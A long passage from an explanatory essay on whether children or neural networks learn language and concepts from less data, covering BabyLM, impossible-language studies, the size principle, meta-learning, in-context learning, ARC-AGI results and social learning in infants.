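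In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children scored 58% on binding at about four and 89% at about six, after hearing perhaps 50% more words. The transformers improved from 53% to 73% as their training text grew tenfold. On questions, the older children in the doll experiment did about twice as well as the younger ones. The children's percentages are not on the same scale as the models', because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences, and nobody can produce a correct question half the time by guessing. Comparing trends is safer, and that comparison favours the children.

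### The BabyLM challenge

Yang and colleagues used standard networks, whereas the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, invites researchers to invent better ones. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track or 100 million in another. The model is then scored on a set of tests that includes BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. People agree with BLiMP's expected answers about 90% of the time.

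Entrants may use their own text or the organizers' collection. The 100-million-word version for 2026, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), contains 28 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is British conversation. The organizers removed offensive text this year after a study found more of it in their supposedly child-friendly collection than in the training text of some larger models.

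In the first two rounds, entrants could train on the same text as often as they liked. In 2024, the organizers noticed that models did better with more computing, which gave rich laboratories an advantage. They also thought it implausible that a child would hear the same text hundreds of times. Since 2025, a model may go through its text only about ten times.

The winning entries have mostly changed the network or its training task. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, alternates between predicting the next word and filling in blanked-out words. In 2025, the best entry on language tasks in the 10-million-word track blanked out the words that the model was worst at predicting. The winner in the 100-million-word track was a diffusion model, which also learns by restoring hidden words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the diffusion model an average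 score of 58.4, below the 63 reached by the organizers' retrained versions of GPT-BERT.

Imitating how children learn has worked less well. The most popular approach has been to order the text from simple to complex, as parents roughly do, but sorting it by hand has not helped consistently. No model that also learned from pictures has beaten the organizers' own, and no model that learned from a teacher model's feedback has beaten the best text-only ones. The organizers dropped the separate tracks for these two methods in 2026, though entrants may still use either.

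The main addition in 2026 was a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe the entry that ranked first when they submitted it. They joined short snippets into longer passages, then used a larger language model to shorten the English text and translate it into the other two languages. Joining the snippets raised the average score by about six points, and rewriting and translating added nearly three more. This approach is sensible engineering, but the result provides little evidence about how children learn. The rewriting removed hesitations and repetitions, which children have to cope with, and the model that did it was trained on far more text than any child hears.

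An AI system led the public rankings in the 10-million-word track on 8 September. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system reviewed the literature, invented methods and ran the experiments itself. The leading entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 65% for a standard model and a total of 127 entries. For 100 million words, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best posted English score of 80.75% at the time of writing.

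GPT-BERT scored higher in 2024, reaching 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. The limit on repetition probably explains part of the difference. GPT-BERT's designers had also replaced two-thirds of the organizers' text with educational web pages and AI-written textbooks.

Bazin and colleagues think that choices like these undermine the competition as a test of the poverty of the stimulus. They note that a child hears a sentence once, while a model that goes through 100 million words ten times gets a billion words of practice. Children may remember and rehearse what they hear, and the organizers suggested something like this at first, but Bazin and colleagues object that they gave no evidence for it. The models were also trained on rather little speech from adults to children. Such speech made up about 10% of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry, and the 2025 winner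 in the 10-million-word track used none. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the share of developmentally plausible text in the first BabyLM collection at 39%.

They also object that the best networks fill in blanks, using the words on both sides of a gap, while a listener hears the words in order. Someone who knows a language can also produce it, but these networks are not built to do that. Networks that only predict the next word are more like a speaker but score lower on BLiMP.

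Bazin and colleagues also argue that networks don't learn as children do, because models score about the same whether they are trained on speech to children or on Wikipedia. If networks learned like children, they say, more realistic input should help. This inference seems weak, because Tseltal children learn to talk on time with little speech directed to them.

Bazin and colleagues are right to conclude that the BabyLM results do not support the claim, made by some psychologists and philosophers, that language models refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. No model trained on a child-scale input of roughly 10 to 100 million words consistently performs like a person. Bazin and colleagues add that the results don't prove the need for inborn grammar either.

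They also point to a test of inductive bias from the first round. Researchers train a model to sort sentences using examples that fit both a surface rule (does "the" come before "a"?) and a grammatical rule (does the main verb end in "-ing"?), then test it on sentences where the rules give different answers. Children face the same problem with auxiliaries. Most entries followed the surface rule, and the winner in the 100-million-word track showed only a weak preference for the grammatical rule.

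### Languages that no one speaks

Another way to study a network's bias is to train it on a language that people could not learn. Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in a 2023 newspaper essay that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. If so, we would learn little from the models' success with English about why children can learn English but not impossible languages.

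Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by altering the BabyLM text to create impossible languages. They shuffled or reversed the words in some languages. In another, they put a marker for the verb's ending exactly four words after the verb, a kind of rule that structure dependence excludes. A small transformer learned the impossible languages less efficiently than ordinary English.

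The result counts against the claim that the languages are equally easy to learn, but it may have little to do with grammar. Shuffling words makes them harder to predict for any learner that relies on nearby words. The rule based on counting four words is a better test, and the difference there was smaller.

Studies of more languages have found weaker effects. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) reported that the same kind of model usually learned a language and its impossible counterpart about equally easily. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 languages. Their model mostly learned the real languages more easily than their impossible versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones.

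They also looked at word order within phrases such as "these three green cups". Languages differ in how they order the four words, but some orders are common around the world and others don't occur. People seem to bring expectations about word order to a new language. Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger (2014) taught English speakers phrases from an artificial language in which one word followed the noun, such as "cups green" and "cups these". When the learners had to use both words with the noun, they mostly said "cups green these", which keeps "green" next to the noun, although they had never heard a phrase with both words and English puts "these" first.

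In Yang's study, the model predicted unattested word orders as well as attested ones, but it generalized better from the attested ones. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (August 2026) reports in its title that models can acquire preferences like people's. General-purpose networks therefore seem to share some human biases about language, but probably in a weaker form.

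### What slow learning implies

The strong reading of the argument now looks false for some of its standard cases, as a claim about learners who have no built-in grammar and get only positive examples. Yang and colleagues also tested the original GPT-2, a 2019 transformer of the same design as their small one but trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Nobody told it which sentences were wrong, yet it scored 95% on islands, including 95% on relative clauses like the one about Ruth, and 79% on questions. So the bias that every learner needs does not have to be specific to grammar.

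The developmental reading has not been refuted, because every model that comes close to human performance was trained on far more words than a child hears. Nativists argue that children start with grammatical knowledge that networks lack, but PoSH-Bench gives this only limited support. Adding the decisive questions did not help the networks, and supplying the grammatical structure of every sentence helped with only some phenomena, so neither alone explains children's advantage.

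A child may also start no closer to the right rule than a network does, but get more evidence from each sentence. If a child learns 2 bits about a rule from a sentence because she can see what the speaker is talking about, and a network learns a tenth of a bit from the words alone, the network needs twenty times as many sentences even if both start with the same prior. The binding results fit this account, since the networks improved steadily but slowly. The question results fit it less well, because more text brought no improvement. Either the sentences gave the networks almost no evidence for the right rule, or the networks' bias kept them from using it.

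## How do people and machines learn a concept from one or a few examples?

A child may need millions of sentences to learn a grammar, but can work out roughly what a new noun means from one or two examples. If someone points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean "Dalmatian", "dog", "animal" or "every dog except Labradors". Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people choose among such meanings.

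They introduced 22 students to Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke a different language. The students saw one "fep" or three, then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the pictures from the same everyday category, such as other breeds of dog. After three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. Three different dogs raised the figure to 91%, and three different animals led students to choose nearly all the animals. (The percentages also cover similar trials with peppers and trucks.)

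If "fep" meant "dog", it would be an odd coincidence for three feps in a row to be Dalmatians. Under the size principle, this coincidence is evidence that "fep" means "Dalmatian", though the second and third examples don't rule out "dog".

Three- and four-year-olds made the same inference with toys. When the experimenter named a single toy three times, children extended the word to 40% of the other toys in its everyday category. When she named three nearly identical toys once each, they extended it to 6%. The children heard the word three times in both cases, so they can't have relied only on how often it was paired with something doglike.

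Xu and Tenenbaum's model is limited to categories of similar things, and its prior favours categories that are clearly distinct from others. It measures a category's size by how much its members differ rather than by how many there are. If one dog in fifty is a Dalmatian, counting dogs would make a single Dalmatian example favour "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 50 to 1, yet most students who saw one such example still extended the word to other dogs.

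The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the students' choices, and at 0.99 once Xu and Tenenbaum added a preference for everyday categories like "dog" and adjusted its strength to fit the data. For the children, the correlation was 0.91 without this preference, and adding it did not improve the fit. Adults may therefore have learned this preference from how people use nouns. But the fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model's categories came from the same students' ratings of how similar the pictures were. Xu and Tenenbaum had asked them to base these ratings on whatever had mattered to them when they chose the feps.

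Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that people narrowed the meaning only when they saw the three examples together, and attributed this to attention, memory and visual comparison. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and found that the narrowing depended on the order of the trials. When people saw single examples first, three examples narrowed their choices strongly, whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the effect vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three Dalmatians does not treat a fourth as the only example.

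The effect appears to be real, but people consider more than the pictures in front of them. Lewis and Frank also describe earlier experiments in which people narrowed a word's meaning only if a well-informed teacher had chosen the examples. The size principle predicts this, since it applies only when the examples come from the concept itself.

### Learning to look at shape

To learn a word from a few examples, a child first has to know which similarities matter. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that two-year-olds extend a new noun to objects of the same shape and mostly ignore size, colour and texture. This shape bias is a useful prior for learning words like "cup" and "chair", but it would mislead a child learning "sand".

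Smith and colleagues (2002) tested whether children could learn the shape bias. Over several weeks, 17-month-olds played with objects from four made-up categories. Each category had its own name and shape, but contained only two objects, which differed in colour and material. The children then extended the names of new objects to others of the same shape. They also learned nouns outside the laboratory much faster than untrained children. A second experiment showed that the training worked only if the children heard names and the categories were well organized.

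The study was small, but it is valuable because the researchers supplied the experience that produced the prior. The children had learned an overhypothesis, that objects with the same name share a shape. Eight objects were enough, perhaps because the researchers spread them over four categories. The learner in the marble example similarly does best by drawing a few marbles from each of many bags.

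### Characters as small programs

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built a program that learns a new written character from a single picture. They used a collection called Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a short program for drawing it:

1. Choose the number of strokes, and divide each stroke into simple pen movements.
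2. Take each movement from a library learned from other alphabets.
3. Choose where each new stroke begins, for example at the end of an earlier stroke or partway along it.
4. To draw one copy, run the program with small variations in movement, position and size, and turn the path into ink.

The prior is based on how common each of these choices was in 30 other alphabets. When the system receives a picture of a new character, it thins the ink to a line, proposes several ways a pen could have traced it, and scores each by its prior probability and how well it reproduces the picture. It can then compare another picture with the character by calculating how probable that picture would be if the same program had drawn it.

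In the main test, the learner saw one new character and had to find it among 20 characters from the same alphabet drawn by someone else. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and the program 3.3%. The error rate was 13.5% for a standard neural network trained on the same 30 alphabets and 8% for a network designed to compare pairs of images. When trained on only five alphabets, the program still had an error rate of about 4%, while the standard network's was over 20%.

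The comparison somewhat favored the program. It learned its library from recordings of pen movements, while the networks were trained only on finished pictures. Its designers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, which is most of what characters have in common.

Networks have since matched the program on this test. In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% with a network that alternates between two images. Researchers tested many other networks on an easier version that mixes characters from different alphabets. A network can therefore recognize a character without knowing about strokes, at least if it has thousands of other drawings to learn from. But the program could also draw, and when judges compared its copies of a new character with people's, they identified the program's only 52% of the time.

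### Taking people's priors away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how well people learn when their priors no longer help. They designed a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. Players got no instructions. The researchers then changed how the game looked but not how it worked, and gave each version to 120 new players.

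| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects look misleading (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

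In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike, so those general expectations helped more than knowing what keys and spikes are for.

Dubey and colleagues note that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Infants expect objects to move as wholes at about two months, but don't recognize particular objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. The match could easily be a coincidence, because there are so few kinds of knowledge to rank.

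The masked games also looked more cluttered, which might slow any player. To check this, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on smaller versions of the games. It did about equally well in most of them, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers think this is because the design of its network includes a bias towards visual similarity. However, the program had little prior knowledge for the masking to disrupt. It needed about four million key presses to finish a simple game that people finished in about 3,000.

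People probably depend on their priors more than the 20 minutes suggest. So many players gave up on the fully masked game that the researchers had to raise the pay to encourage them to finish. Those who finished still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left.

Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid extra rewards in empty space. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like an agent with a bad universal prior, the players never gathered the data that would have corrected their assumption.

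### Giving a machine similar priors

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a game-playing system that starts with some of the expectations people have. It assumes that a game contains kinds of objects, that something happens when two objects touch, and that some condition wins or loses the game. It uses Bayes' rule to find the rules that best explain what it has seen. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. It then simulates possible moves to find a way to win.

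The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, measuring efficiency by how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a well-known reinforcement learning network, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

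EMPA's planning matters as well as its prior. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly at games that require several steps in the right order. A learner with a model of the game can also adopt a new goal without starting again. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent player of the Atari game *Frostbite* could do this with little or no extra learning.

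But EMPA starts with a lot of built-in knowledge. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it describes games in a subset of the language in which they were written. For games with ten kinds of object, that leaves more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. If all of them were equally plausible, identifying the right one would take about 125 bits of information, which a learner could well collect in a few hundred carefully chosen moves. Without that language, the learner would also have to discover that objects and collisions matter. The results therefore show how much the right prior helps, but not how a machine could acquire one.

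### Training a bias into a network

A system can acquire a bias through meta-learning, which means practising on many tasks so that it can learn new ones faster. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to give a network a preference for simple languages. They wrote a Bayesian model that combines a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating symbols, and assigns higher prior probability to languages that need fewer of them. They drew 25,000 artificial languages from this prior for the network to practise on.

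For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, the starting weights suited learning in general rather than any one language.

McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 languages it had never seen. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program that another team had written for the task, while a network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many to do as well. Their network learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

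The network could also learn from ordinary English, which was too complex for the Bayesian program. After training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, it predicted new sentences only slightly better than a standard network. Its advantage was larger with less text, as one would expect, because a bias matters less as data accumulate. It also handled repeated structures such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen" better than the standard network did.

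Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that the network has a good starting point rather than a Bayesian prior. A prior keeps affecting what a learner concludes, but nothing in this network's later training holds it to simple languages. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued training, the network's predictions for new strings got worse.

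They also object that the original test covered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one language, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the network could tell where strings with up to 38 A's should end, but failed on every longer string. Training on a hundred times as many examples raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any number of A's.

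The second objection is more serious. A good starting point combined with a short training run is still an inductive bias, but the failure on long strings suggests that it is not quite the bias McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale and colleagues (2025) found that practice on a single language can help a network as much as practice on 5,000, provided the network can learn a useful mechanism, such as a counter, from that language. McCoy and Griffiths's network may also have learned useful mechanisms instead of a ranking of languages by simplicity.

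Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to teach a network to combine words systematically. People learned a tiny language in which "lug" meant a blue circle, "wif" meant a green one, and "lug blicket wif" meant blue, green, blue. They interpreted about 81% of new combinations correctly. The network practised on 100,000 similar puzzles. The words had different meanings in each puzzle, so it had to work them out from the examples rather than memorize them. It got about 82% right on the same test people took. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to copy the kinds of mistakes people make. The network failed completely on another test that required longer outputs than it had practised.

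### In-context learning

When given a new puzzle, Lake and Baroni's network used the examples in its input without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to it in 2020 with GPT-3. Given a few English words with their French translations, the model would translate the next word, although they had trained it only to predict text.

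Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, as a form of Bayesian inference. Most documents keep to one subject and format, so a model can predict a document better if it infers the kind of document from the first lines. A list of translated words looks like the start of a longer list, and the model continues it. On this account, the prior comes from the training text, and the examples in the prompt are the data. Even if the model had learned a million equally common tasks, the examples would need to provide only about 20 bits of information to identify one.

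Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) found evidence that examples often serve mainly to identify the task. They gave models example sentences with labels such as "positive" and "negative", but assigned the labels at random. The models classified new sentences almost as well as with correct labels, so they can't have learned what the labels meant from the examples. But when Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently swapped the labels, large models often followed the swapped labels, so they could apparently learn a rule that contradicted their prior. Small models kept to the usual meanings.

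The variety of the earlier data also matters. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to find the formula behind a set of numbers. Transformers trained on few formulas treated every new problem as if it used one of those formulas. The networks could find new formulas from the examples only after training on many thousands.

How sample-efficient in-context learning is depends on whether one counts the data used in pretraining. GPT-3 needed only a handful of examples in its prompt, but it had already trained on about 300 billion tokens. McCoy and Griffiths wanted to separate a learner's bias from its earlier experience of a language, which is hard to do with such a model. They generated all of their practice languages from a 21-kilobyte file, while the text used to train large models typically takes up hundreds of gigabytes. People have earlier experience too, since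 a student who guesses what "fep" means already knows thousands of nouns.

### ARC-AGI and the priors it assumes

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to compare how well people and machines learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same type, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions.

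The table shows scores in per cent from ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organization that runs the tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

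The best models have solved all three versions of ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 8% to 100% in about four months, though many smaller models still score below 10%.

Speed of learning matters as well as success. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra, an earlier model released in September, with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Astra's score fell from 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning to 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write.

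Astra's notes used a shorthand it had invented to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make. EMPA used similar descriptions, but in a language its designers had supplied. A general model with enough earlier training can evidently create such a language itself.

Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games require only "core knowledge". Psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke use this term for what infants seem to understand early, including objects, small numbers, basic geometry and the idea that agents have goals. If so, a person's education and culture give her little advantage in the games.

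This is doubtful for adults. Dubey and colleagues point out that players expect a game to have a goal, and expect to make progress by moving up and to the right. Players have also learned how arrow keys work, and when the researchers reversed the keys in their own game, the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to almost three. ARC Prize did not select its players for experience with puzzles, but most of them had probably used screens for years.

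Critics have also argued that the format put machines at a disadvantage. Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, suggested in 2024 that language models failed many of the original puzzles because the grids were large, not because the rules were hard. People see a whole grid at once, while those models received it as a long string of numbers. The latest scores show that models have overcome any such disadvantage, but they don't show how much human scores depend on years of using screens. Researchers could test this with adults who have rarely used screens.

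## How much do social contact and curiosity save a child?

When a toddler points at a dog and her father says "dog", she hears the word for something she chose herself. Many psychologists think exchanges like this, more than any inborn grammar, explain how children learn from so little language.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that children learn words and constructions by working out what other people are trying to tell them, usually during shared activities such as meals and games. Alison Gopnik, also a psychologist, compares young children to scientists, who form hypotheses and test them with experiments. In 2025 Caroline Rowland and colleagues published a framework that combines social and active learning. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Under the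 framework, children learn faster because of how they learn, not how much information they receive. They crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at what interests them, and they see, hear and touch the same thing at once.

In terms of Bayes' rule, nativists think the child has a better prior, while Rowland and her colleagues think the child gets more information from each observation, and both could be right.

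### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose a machine runs only when a dial with 1,024 positions is set above some threshold. A learner who tries the middle position rules out half of the possible thresholds, whether or not the machine runs. Each further test can halve the rest, so she can find the threshold in ten tests (2^10 = 1,024).

A learner who sees random positions does much worse, because most of them soon fall outside the range where the threshold could still be. Ten random examples leave about 170 possible thresholds on average, and a hundred leave about 20. To be certain, she has to see the positions on either side of the threshold, which takes about 1,500 random draws. Someone who knows the threshold could teach it to her with those two examples.

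Rui Castro and colleagues (2008) gave adults a task like this, finding the boundary between two kinds of egg in a series of gradually changing shapes. People who chose which eggs to ask about learned faster than people who saw random ones, though not as fast as someone who always halved the range.

Choosing which positions to test saves less on other problems. If the machine runs at only one of the 1,024 positions, each failed test rules out a single position, so a learner who chooses needs about 500 tests on average, compared with about 1,000 random examples. Choosing well also requires a prior, since halving the range makes sense only if the learner expects a threshold.

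Curiosity should therefore help children more with learning words than with learning grammar. A child who wants to know what something is called can point at it and will often get a clear answer. She can test a rule of grammar only by saying a sentence and seeing how her parents react, and she learns very little from that.

There is good evidence that infants choose what to learn about. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. Katarina Begus and colleagues (2014) showed 16-month-olds how to use various objects, and the infants learned better when they had just pointed at the object.

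The psychologist Chen Yu studies such choices in a laboratory built like an apartment, which Oppenheimer (2026) describes in *Baby Geniuses*. Parents and babies wear eye trackers while they play, and nearly 30 cameras on the ceiling and walls record them. In 2018 Sven Bambach, Yu and two colleagues trained image-recognition networks on either toddlers' or their parents' views of the same toys during play. The networks recognized the toys better when trained on the toddlers' views, which included more large close-ups and more unusual angles. This is unusually direct evidence that children collect good data, because the researchers changed only the source of the pictures. Some of the advantage may come from toddlers' short arms, which keep toys close to the face, rather than from curiosity.

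### Live speakers and recordings

Towards the end of their first year, infants get worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language does not distinguish. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a little foreign speech could reverse this. American nine-month-olds spent 12 sessions, less than five hours in all, with native Mandarin speakers. Afterwards they told certain Mandarin sounds apart better than infants whose sessions had been in English. Other infants who received the same speakers and materials on video or as audio only showed no measurable learning.

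The result doesn't show what the live speakers contributed. The University of Washington's *Researchers learning about language learning* (2003) notes that the infants with recordings paid significantly less attention, so a sufficiently interesting recording might have worked. Infants do learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes infants who became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and others who became sensitive to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played in the background at home.

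Patricia Kuhl's group later let infants start Mandarin video clips by touching a screen. Brain recordings showed stronger signs of learning in infants who did this with another baby than in infants who did it alone. Since the other baby knew no Mandarin, having another baby there probably helps partly by keeping infants alert.

A live speaker can also show a child what a word refers to. Dare Baldwin tested this in the early 1990s. While an infant looked at one toy, an adult looked into a bucket at another toy and said a new word. By about 18 months, infants took the word to mean the toy in the bucket. A learner that connected words with whatever it was looking at would have picked the wrong toy. If a room contains 16 things that a word might name, knowing which one the speaker is looking at provides 4 bits of information.

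But a child gets those bits only if she assumes that people tend to look at what they are talking about. *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants* reports a stronger view, that even beginners must infer what a speaker intends before they can learn what a word means. So the social explanation still requires a prior, but the child has to know less in advance about grammar and more about people. She could have learned some of what she knows about people, since even a young infant has seen adults look at thousands of things just before picking them up.

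### Learning from a helpful teacher

Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a model in 2008 of how a learner should reason about examples that a teacher has chosen. It consists of two rules, each of which refers to the other:

learner's belief in h after example d ∝ teacher's probability of choosing d if h is true × prior on h

teacher's probability of choosing d if h is true ∝ learner's belief in h after seeing d

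The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner's rule is Bayes' rule. The teacher's rule is to prefer examples that will make the learner believe the truth.

Suppose a toy squeaks, and there is an even chance that it also lights up. If it does light up, someone who handles it carelessly is equally likely to reveal only the squeak or both effects. A child who sees only the squeak should then favour "it only squeaks" by 2 to 1. A teacher who knows about the light would reason that showing only the squeak leaves the child with a one in three belief in the light, while showing both makes the child certain. In the model, the teacher chooses between the two demonstrations in proportion to those beliefs, and so shows only the squeak a quarter of the time. A child who knows this and sees only the squeak should favour "it only squeaks" by 4 to 1. If teacher and child each take the other's reasoning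 into account again, the odds rise to 6 to 1, then 8 to 1, and so on. The child's extra confidence comes entirely from her beliefs about the teacher, since she has seen the same squeak each time.

She will be wrong if the teacher just forgot about the light. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) looked for this kind of mistake using a toy with a squeaker and several less obvious functions. In one condition, an adult taught preschoolers about the squeaker. In a protocol published by JoVE, a video journal, the adult says, "This is how my toy works!" and squeaks it again. In other conditions, the adult broke off after the demonstration, seemed not to know the toy, or only drew attention to it.

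The children who got the full lesson played almost only with the squeaker, while the others explored widely. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because those children saw a knowledgeable adult demonstrate the squeaker but had no reason to think she had finished. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. This makes sense, because a teacher may leave out what an adult already knows.

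Lessons don't always have this effect. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) reports that instruction limited what preschoolers discovered about a toy only when it came with a demonstration. This fits the model, since a child who hasn't seen one can't draw conclusions from what the demonstration left out.

Fei Xu and Tenenbaum also tested whether learners care who chose the examples. In their study, 14 adults and 24 children saw three objects of the same narrow kind, all with the same made-up name. For some participants, a teacher chose all three. The others saw one and picked two more themselves. Those with a teacher gave the word a narrower meaning. Learners who had picked similar objects to avoid mistakes had no reason to think the word excluded less similar ones, just as a player who proposes her own numbers learns little about which concept is narrower.

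Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated this study five times with adults. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the five, but one of those was the last and by far the most reliable, with 347 participants and a sample size fixed in advance. When they pooled all the data, including the original study's, the effect was about a third as large as Xu and Tenenbaum's. Adults evidently consider who chose the examples, but less than the first study suggested, and Lewis and Frank did not retest children.

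### Are infants born expecting lessons?

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think evolution prepared infants to learn from teachers, an idea they call natural pedagogy. Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, divide it into three parts: infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, expect that person to refer to something, and assume that what they learn is true of that kind of thing in general. *Meaning as mentalization* lists the signals as eye contact, turn-taking and the sing-song speech adults use with babies, and says infants may recognize them by four or five months.

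The expectation about kinds would save the most data. An infant who sees an adult crack one nut with a stone, and treats this as a lesson about nuts in general, needs no further examples. This expectation would be an overhypothesis, like the belief that the marbles within any one bag are all the same colour. If the expectation is inborn, natural pedagogy is also a nativist theory, though about teaching instead of grammar.

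The evidence that children are born expecting to be taught is weak. Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if the adult had first looked them in the eye or spoken to them in baby talk. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, got the same result with an adult who looked down and shivered before turning to the object. Shivering is not a way of addressing a baby, so the infants in the 2008 study may have followed the adult's gaze because she had caught their attention. *The cultural evolution of teaching* adds that newborns and young infants don't consistently prefer direct eye contact to averted eyes, and attributes children's readiness to learn from adults to more general social dispositions. Neither criticism rules out that somewhat older children expect to be taught, perhaps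 because they often have been.

### Children whom adults seldom address

The Tseltal children Casillas studied learned to talk on time although people rarely spoke to them. This is a serious problem for any theory that children learn efficiently mostly because people tailor speech to them.

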